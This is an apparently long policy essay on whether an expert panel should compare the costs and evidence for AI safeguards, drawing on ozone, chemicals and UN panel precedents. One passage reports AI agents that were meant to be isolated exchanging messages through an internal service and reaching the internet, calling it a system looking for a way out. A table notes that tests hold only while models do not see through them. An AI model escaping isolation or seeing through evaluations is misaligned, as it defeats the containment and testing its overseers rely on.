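The numbers in this example are invented. Testing costs $200 million a year across all developers. Without testing, there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that AI makes possible, with damage of $100 billion. Testing would prevent a fifth of such disasters. It would therefore avoid an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × $100 billion, or $400 million, in harm each year, at a cost of 50 cents per dollar of harm avoided.

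Now let each number vary while the others stay put:

| Quantity | Range | Cost per dollar of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $100 million to $400 million | $0.25 to $1 |
| Share prevented | 50% down to 1% | $0.20 to $10 |
| Chance of disaster each year | 10% down to 0.1% | $0.10 to $10 |

Testing is worthwhile across the fourfold range of possible costs, but it could be a bargain or a waste of money depending on how well it works or how likely a disaster is. If all three vary together, the estimate ranges from 2 cents to $400, a 20,000-fold difference. Knowing the exact cost would narrow that to 5,000-fold, while knowing both the exact chance of a disaster and the exact share that testing prevents would narrow it to fourfold.

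The table holds the size of the harm fixed, but that size is no better known. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the typical disaster caused $1 billion in damage, each dollar of harm avoided would cost $50.

The ranges for chance and effect are wide because AI risk is hard to quantify. Since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures. If a pump fails one time in 100, and its backup independently does the same, both fail one time in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works when engineers can list the ways a system fails, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI model working in an open-ended setting. Most analyses of catastrophic AI risk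 describe scenarios without giving probabilities, so they are hard to use for deciding which safeguard should come first.

The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software service, although the company had meant to isolate them from each other. They also reached the internet through that service. The two barriers looked independent but shared a weak point, and a system looking for a way out is likely to find such points.

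A panel that published 50 cents as its answer would therefore mislead people. It could instead calculate how well testing would have to work to pay for itself. With a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, testing would need to prevent 10% of such disasters. With a 10% chance, it would need to prevent only 2%. With a 0.1% chance, it would need to prevent 200%, which is impossible, so under those assumptions no test at this price could pay for itself. A minister can compare these figures with her own estimate of the danger. They are conditional statements of the kind the IPCC uses, so they don't prescribe policy.

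### What stands in the way

The largest obstacle is that companies hold the data. The ozone panels could check what industry told them because rivals sat on the same committees and scientists could measure the gases in the air. No instrument can detect an AI company's near misses from outside. Bommasani describes the evidence on what people use AI models for as "very minimal", and without more of it nobody can say how often a safeguard interferes with legitimate work.

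The public knows about monitoring costs and response times because OpenAI chose to publish them. Its rival Anthropic made the opposite decision about pausing that August. Anthropic pointed to its 186-page risk report and argued that it had no need to slow down while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both positions rest mainly on internal evidence, so an outsider can't easily tell whether one company was too cautious or the other too confident. Companies with good results also have more reason to share them, which would make safeguards look better than they are.

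The review of Canada's plasma torch offers a partial model for reviewing AI test results, since a few experts examined confidential data on everyone else's behalf. But Canada submitted its data because it wanted the Parties' approval. A developer gains nothing similar from an international panel, and the UN AI Panel has no power to demand documents. Developers would probably share detailed data only if governments made it a condition of something they need, such as permission to sell or a public contract.

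The pace of change is another obstacle. In November 2026 METR estimated that the length of software task AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, about the time an ozone task force gets to write a report. The costs of safeguards also change. Anthropic's first trial of its filters added 23.7% to computing costs, but a year later the company described filters that add about 1%. A panel would have to date every estimate and name the generation of models tested. Some facts change more slowly, such as how many qualified evaluators a country has or whether a company can stop a job within a minute.

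AI's harms also differ in kind, from sexual abuse images to cyberattacks on hospitals to the gradual loss of people's ability to tell true from false. The ozone depletion potential let experts add up the effects of very different chemicals because all of them did the same kind of damage. To add up AI's harms, a panel would have to decide, for example, how many stolen identities equal one death, which is a value judgement. The panel could sensibly report each kind of harm separately and leave governments to weigh them against each other.

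Delay is the hardest cost to estimate because it depends on what everyone else does. A company that stops training for two weeks on its own falls two weeks behind its rivals. If all companies stop together, none falls behind, but users still wait longer for any benefits from the models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a pause coordinated with rival labs in September, but agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui. A panel could estimate the cost of any measure that slows developers down twice, first for a country or company acting alone and then for all of them acting together. Governments could use the difference to judge the value of an agreement.

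Release dates also matter for defence. If defenders have a brief advantage, holding back a model could use up some of the time they have to fix their systems, but releasing it could also help attackers. Much of the fear of falling behind, particularly between the United States and China, is military and therefore outside the UN AI Panel's remit, so the Panel could at best estimate part of this cost.

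### What a panel could compare now

These obstacles are a strong argument against publishing one ranking of all safeguards by total benefit, but they matter much less for narrower comparisons. If two safeguards act against the same harm, the chance and size of that harm are the same for both and cancel out of the formula, leaving only the cost of each safeguard divided by the share of the harm it prevents.

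In the invented example from earlier, filters cost $5 million a year and blocked 90% of weapons-related requests, while training a model to refuse cost $1 million and blocked 60%. That is about $56,000 per percentage point for filters and $17,000 for refusal training. Going from 60% to 90%, however, costs an extra $4 million, or about $133,000 for each additional point. A government has to judge whether those 30 points are worth that much, and it can do so without knowing the exact probability of a biological attack.

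A panel can also grade how good the evidence is. Bommasani points to health policy, where reviewers use the GRADE system to rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low, and reviewers then raise or lower the rating. They might rate the evidence from Anthropic's filter trial as moderate for blocking requests and very low for preventing attacks. Giving both grades would stop readers from taking evidence that the filter blocks requests as proof that it prevents attacks.

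A first attempt at grading the six safeguards might look like this. The grades are rough, and another reviewer could reasonably move any of them by a step.

| Safeguard | Feasible now? | What is known about cost | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training or use | Yes, at one company at least | 20% extra computing for monitoring; no figure for pauses | Low |
| Testing before release | Yes, while models don't see through the tests | Very little | Low |
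| Independent audits | In part, for want of a standard | Estimates for much smaller systems | Very low |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Probably small | Low |
| Security for weights | Yes, for models that stay private | Mixed up with ordinary security spending | Very low |
| Tools for society | In part, depending on public money | Spread over many payers | Very low |

No grade is above "low", but the table is still worth paying experts to produce, partly because the grades are low for different reasons. More research could settle how reliable tests are. The evidence on weight security exists only inside companies and intelligence agencies, so more academic work would change little. Paterson told GESDA that he would redesign even the IPCC around specific questions from policymakers about which policies work, and a table like this would at least show them which questions researchers can answer.

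The table also leaves out the value of the data a safeguard produces, which the worked example brings in. If most of the uncertainty is about the chance of harm and the share prevented, a safeguard that produces data on either is worth more than the harm it directly prevents. Incident reports help estimate how often things go wrong, and outside tests help show which safeguards work. Weight security may prevent more harm than either, but it would add little information for the next assessment.

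## Where an options panel for AI could sit, and the case for and against it

Experts could already compare safeguards that act against the same harm, but no international body has the job. There are four broad ways to organise the work, including leaving it to others. They differ mainly in who may question the experts and who receives the answers.

| Design | Who compares safeguards | Who sets the questions | Who receives the work | What it would take |
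|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | No international body | The UN AI Panel | General Assembly and Global Dialogue | Nothing new |
| Working group or thematic briefs | Panel members, with outside experts | The Panel, after hearing governments | General Assembly and Global Dialogue | A decision by the Panel |
| Separate technology and economics panel | A new group of experts | Governments | Governments, alongside the UN AI Panel's report | A General Assembly resolution and money |
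| Body outside the UN | The host's experts | The host and its funders | The host's members and the public | A willing host |

### Leaving options to others

The UN radiation committee leaves safety standards and economics to other bodies. It reports directly to the General Assembly, which funds it from the UN's regular budget. Governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. Velasco and colleagues credit the committee's standing to this separation of science from policy, and they want the UN AI Panel to diagnose problems without recommending policies.

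A panel that compared the cost of safeguards would not regulate anyone, so the argument for separation does not apply to it. The radiation committee can also stop at findings because the International Atomic Energy Agency acts on them. For AI, the closest equivalents to the Agency are standards bodies, national AI safety institutes and the Global Dialogue, and none of them has a duty to turn the Panel's findings into costed measures.

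Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, doubted that the radiation model would suit AI. Radiation science is fairly stable and the committee can set economics aside, whereas AI changes quickly and is tied to economic and security interests. They proposed two coordinated reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on the most advanced AI, hosted elsewhere. They wanted assessments to be "policy-neutral", meaning they would prescribe no actions or solutions.

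There are now two reports, and governments don't help draft either. The General Assembly created an independent UN panel, closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC, and the Safety Report continued separately. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the coverage of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They suggested linking the reports through, for example, shared experts and a formal memorandum under which the UN would request the Safety Report each year. Bengio, who leads both, is the most visible link today.

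The UN AI Panel has been accused of taking sides even though it keeps to findings. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to its definition of AI, which leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He thought the Panel chose this wording to sound neutral but made a political choice, because governments that adopt the definition may lose sight of who is responsible. He also pointed out that in the same report the Panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

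### A working group inside the UN AI Panel

This would be the easiest change to make. The UN General Assembly's resolution lets the Panel set up working groups as needed and consult outside experts informally. The resolution contains almost no rules of procedure, so the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own, as Tony Oweke explained for the Council on Foreign Relations. They could create a group on safeguards without anyone else's approval. Its natural first task would be the brief on governance instruments that the Panel already plans. The IPCC's Working Group III is a precedent for such a group.

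The idea of having experts study remedies is older than the Panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-authored, described a possible Commission on Frontier AI that would build agreement on the technology's opportunities and risks and on how to manage them. One suggested topic, the effect of AI regulation on innovation, is a question about cost. The commission would inform policy without prescribing it, and a separate organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper named the ozone treaty's science panel as a model but not its technology panel, which does some of the work the paper proposed for the commission.

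They were not sure that such a commission would work. The IPCC could draw on 14,000 papers for a recent report, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. They also worried that a commission with broad political representation might not agree on much, and thought that quicker, less formal panels might do better.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written while governments were still negotiating the Panel's terms, set out a more detailed plan. A council of 40 member states would sit at the top and approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. The committee would oversee four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, impacts on society, access to AI, and development goals. None of these groups has safeguards as its main subject, though a fifth could be added for that purpose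 without changing the other four.

Under the plan's voting rules, any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent to the annual report, but it would need two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 members, to change the wording. In the IPCC, a single government can hold up a sentence, so the cuts of 2014 would have been much harder to make under the plan's rules.

But IPCC authors can refuse a wording that the research doesn't support, while under this plan 27 governments could overrule the experts and, for instance, lower an inconvenient cost estimate. The report as a whole would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 governments could block it. An options panel would be safer if governments could only add footnotes, which would let them disagree in public without changing the numbers.

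Governments did not adopt the council. In the negotiations, according to Oweke, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the UN AI Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. A drawback of the resulting independence is that governments have no formal way to send the Panel a request that it must answer, whereas the ozone treaty's technology panel gets precise questions from governments.

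Assessing options inside the Panel would have other weaknesses. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Cost estimates need more scrutiny than most findings, because somebody will lose money if governments act on them. The Panel's 40 members are part-time and meet mainly online, and the various UN agencies that support them compete with one another for money and mandates. If one group writes both the findings and the estimates, a government that dislikes an estimate can use it to discredit the findings.

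### A separate panel that answers requests

The arrangement closest to the ozone treaty's would be a second panel of engineers, economists, evaluators and people who buy and use AI. Governments would send it questions. It would report to the same meeting as the UN AI Panel, and neither panel would approve the other's work.

Governments might want to know how countries with no evaluators of their own could get new models tested. The General Assembly could ask this in a resolution, and a task force would then compare the price and limits of three options, such as a shared regional testing centre, reliance on another country's tests, and contracts with private evaluators. Meanwhile, the UN AI Panel would report on what tests can and cannot detect, and delegates would discuss both reports at the next Global Dialogue.

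The European Chemicals Agency already divides its work much like this. When a government proposes restricting a chemical in the EU, one committee judges the risk and whether the restriction would reduce it, and another judges the costs and benefits to society, including the availability of substitutes. Unlike the ozone technology panel, both committees give an opinion on the proposal. The European Commission then drafts a rule and member states vote on it.

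Their work on PFAS is a good test of the division. In early 2023 five European governments proposed restricting more than 10,000 of these substances. In 2026 the risk committee backed a broad restriction and warned that exemptions would allow pollution to continue. The economics committee's draft opinion also supported a restriction, but with exemptions where a ban would cost society too much. Anyone reading both opinions can see the benefits and harms of each exemption. A single committee might have settled on a compromise that hid this trade-off.

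The drawback is that the process is slow. EU law gives the committees about a year, but they received more than 5,600 comments on PFAS and needed three years. Such a delay is a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals, because the kind of model a safeguard protects may no longer be in use by the end.

The Stockholm Convention's review committee works in sequence instead, turning to control measures only after it has judged that the risk warrants global action. This saves the committee from costing remedies for a harm that turns out to be minor, but it takes time. The EU proposed adding the pesticide chlorpyrifos to the treaty in 2021, and governments agreed to do so in 2025. Applying the sequence strictly to AI would worsen the evidence dilemma, since work on remedies would not start until experts had finished assessing the risk. The ozone panels avoided this delay by working on risks and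 remedies at the same time.

The Stockholm committee offers a better model of voting than the one Morse, Trager and Lall proposed for AI. When its experts cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority. They did so over the pesticide endosulfan in 2009 and 2010, despite objections from India, then the largest producer, and governments listed the chemical in 2011. Governments nominate these experts, so politics can influence the committee, but a vote among people who have read the evidence is still less dangerous than a vote among states on what the scientific conclusions should be.

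The main difficulty for an AI panel is that it would have no one to send it requests. The ozone treaty's members instruct their panels through joint decisions, while the Global Dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs. The Assembly could set the AI panel's questions itself or empower the Dialogue to choose them. A short annual resolution with three or four questions would be enough.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) went further and proposed a global roadmap that would include a common framework for testing frontier models, which the UN AI Panel would help develop. Writing a testing framework is closer to setting a standard than to comparing options, so it fits poorly with the Panel's obligation not to prescribe. A technology panel could compare existing testing methods and leave the choice to governments.

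### A host outside the UN

In 2024, when the network of national AI safety institutes was new, Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for their independent report on advanced AI. They described the ratings as initial indications.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust to political disputes | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
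| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries that publishes regular economic forecasts. The International Science Council is a non-governmental body of scientific organisations from around the world. For a report on risks, the choice between the three is close. For work on costs, the OECD looks better than the table suggests, because it routinely estimates what policies cost. But China is not a member, and Chinese companies build many of the leading models. It would also be hard to persuade poorer countries to accept estimates of who should pay for safety if they came from a group of rich countries.

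An outside report can influence governments without any formal link to the UN. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. Its main result was that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year, while doing nothing would cost at least 5%. Economists attacked the weight it gave to people not yet born, which makes future damage look larger. Because Stern had published that assumption, his critics could substitute their own and see how much the result changed. The debate was useful, but one government had chosen both the question and the author.

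Outsiders could also take on the smaller job of measuring what policies do. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs asks how anyone will know whether an AI rule works without comparing a country's risk level from year to year. She suggests that the OECD's or UNESCO's existing AI observatory could collect that information in many countries and pass it to the UN AI Panel, which would stay neutral on which policies to adopt. Alternatively, countries could assess themselves and report to the UN, as they do on epidemics. That would be cheaper for the UN, but the reports would vary a lot in quality and some would never arrive.

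The options panel could also sit within the Safety Report, whose writers already cover safeguards and don't need a UN vote. But they would have to recruit economists, and the report would find it harder to avoid endorsing a regulatory approach if it included cost estimates.

### The case against

Many scientists fear that addressing policy options at all will lose them the trust that makes their findings useful. One bad precedent is an international assessment of farming science that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. According to Velasco and colleagues, its reports advocated ecological farming and criticised industrial agriculture, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the final assessment.

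The farming experts took a side, however, which an options panel would not do. The ozone technology panel has published costs for decades, and governments have often ignored its figures while continuing to ask for more. An options panel would still probably lose some goodwill, because a country whose companies would bear the cost can dispute an estimate even if the panel recommends nothing. This is a reason to keep the options experts separate from the UN AI Panel, so that a dispute over costs does not spread to the evidence on risk.

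*Capture by companies.* AI developers hold the data and employ many of the people who understand it. Governments of all kinds agreed that the UN AI Panel should be independent of big technology firms, yet Oweke counts four of its 40 members who work mainly for one. An options panel would need more people from these companies, which would share an interest in making safeguards look expensive.

Morse and colleagues would allow at most three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20, and would hear companies through a separate advisory council. The council could add a footnote to the report only if all its members agreed. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect confidential data from developers, then combine and anonymise it before publication. These measures would help, though allowing only three experts with industry ties also limits what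 the group knows. Hospitals, banks and insurers could have the role that chemical users had on the ozone committees. Industry already influences governments, since much of the public information on what safeguards cost comes from OpenAI.

Unlike the ozone panels, an options panel for AI would have no treaty limits to help governments meet, because governments have agreed on none. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (July 2026) described the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, as moving apart.

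Assessments can come before treaties. The IPCC finished its first report two years before governments signed the climate convention. An AI panel would also have clients already, because regulators in the EU, California and elsewhere have to decide what to require of developers. But if a panel answers to everyone, there may be nobody in particular waiting for its report, and it will then choose its own questions and drift towards what interests its members. This is the strongest objection to a large standing panel, but it is a much weaker objection to a working group, which can answer one question and dissolve. According to Pouget and colleagues, the UN's biodiversity panel forms and dissolves its working groups in this way, with some loss of consistency.

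One objection is that another panel would duplicate existing work and move too slowly. The same few hundred specialists already write for the Safety Report, the UN AI Panel, national institutes and the OECD. A new panel would compete for their time and for money that the UN does not have. The safeguards it assessed might be out of date by the time it reported.

The new panel would overlap little with the others if it kept to costs and comparisons, which they largely leave out. It could also be fast if it were small and took narrow questions. The PFAS opinions took three years because they covered thousands of substances and their uses across a whole economy. The UN AI Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event. UN agencies also convene a group of 15 to 20 marine scientists who can turn quickly to new threats such as plastic in the oceans, although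 their advice has to pass through several agencies before it reaches governments. The shortage of people is a harder objection to answer, and a panel would not be worth creating if it pulled the best evaluators away from their work on models.

### The case for

Guterres has asked governments for a framework within a year, and they will choose safeguards whether or not anyone has compared the options. A comparison would give the developing countries' bloc, which asked the UN AI Panel for actionable recommendations, much of what it needs to act. It would still respect the ban on prescription that India and Switzerland defended.

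Sceptics can reply that bad numbers may be worse than none, because ministers will remember the single figure and forget the range around it. This is a real risk for estimates of a safeguard's total benefit, but a much smaller one for the narrower comparisons that experts could make now.

Some advocates want a panel to do much more. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, proposes a panel that would give governments expert recommendations, including unrequested ones, evaluate whether AI policies work, and settle disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination and intellectual property.

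If an AI panel made recommendations, it would face the danger that sank the farming assessment. Settling disputes would put scientists in the position of the methyl bromide committee, ruling on claims they cannot check. Evaluating policies is a better proposal. The ozone technology panel's terms forbid it to judge national plans, but an AI panel could compare types of rule across many countries, such as mandatory and voluntary incident reporting, without grading any one government.

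*Without an options panel, the advice comes from interested parties.* At a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI and security on 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what frontier models can do. Xinhua reported both sets of proposals in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

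The proposals may all be good, but ministers heard them from the heads of companies that would have to comply, and that might gain if smaller rivals found compliance harder. No independent body had estimated what the proposals would cost or how well they would work.

At the same meeting, Bengio called for a shared system for reporting incidents and for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. The press report described him as co-chair of the Panel, which makes no recommendations. He is entitled to his opinions, and many governments want to hear them. But if the Panel's co-chair is going to be asked what to do, a published comparison of policy options would help him and his listeners.

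Companies would lobby an options panel too, perhaps harder than they lobby delegates, because one estimate could affect rules in dozens of countries. Publishing experts' interests and putting rivals on the same committee, as the ozone treaty does, would not stop this. But it would let outsiders see some of the lobbying, and much more than they can see of private meetings with ministers.

The European Commission wrote its own impact assessment for the AI Act, but many poorer states have too few analysts to do the same. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary of the 2026 Dialogue identified lasting gaps in technical and institutional capacity that affect which countries can govern AI. A government without analysts can copy the EU's rules, accept what a vendor offers or do nothing. A shared comparison of policy options would give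 it a fourth choice at almost no cost to itself.

General estimates do not always fit local conditions, as the methyl bromide requests showed, and some governments might prefer to spend the money on training their own people. But trained officials would still need information to work from. The UN General Assembly has already encouraged UN agencies to use the Panel's work when they help countries build expertise, so those agencies could bring a comparison of safeguards to the ministries that need it most.

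### Steps open under the present rules

Governments can start by asking the UN AI Panel to compare particular safeguards. Its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and any delegation can make the request there. The Panel may decline, since it chooses its own briefs, but a request from several regions at once, on one well-defined question, would be hard to refuse.

The second Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, who must hold consultations in which governments agree on priority areas for AI governance. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so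 a debate about creating a new panel could easily stall. Governments would find it easier to agree on a list of the safeguards they most want experts to compare, and that list would suit any of the panel designs.

The consultations feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Assembly could add safeguards and their costs to the Panel's task of assessing opportunities, risks and impacts. It could let the Dialogue put questions to the Panel, or create a second panel with its own members and budget. It could also leave the arrangement unchanged or end it.

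The Assembly can act by majority, but a vote would not give an options panel companies' cost data. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, and most of the companies that know what safeguards cost are American. If the United States opposed a new UN panel, that panel could still use published research and figures from companies elsewhere, but it would have to estimate many American costs from outside. In that case, the governments that support the Safety Report could ask its writers for a first chapter on costs, which would not need a resolution.
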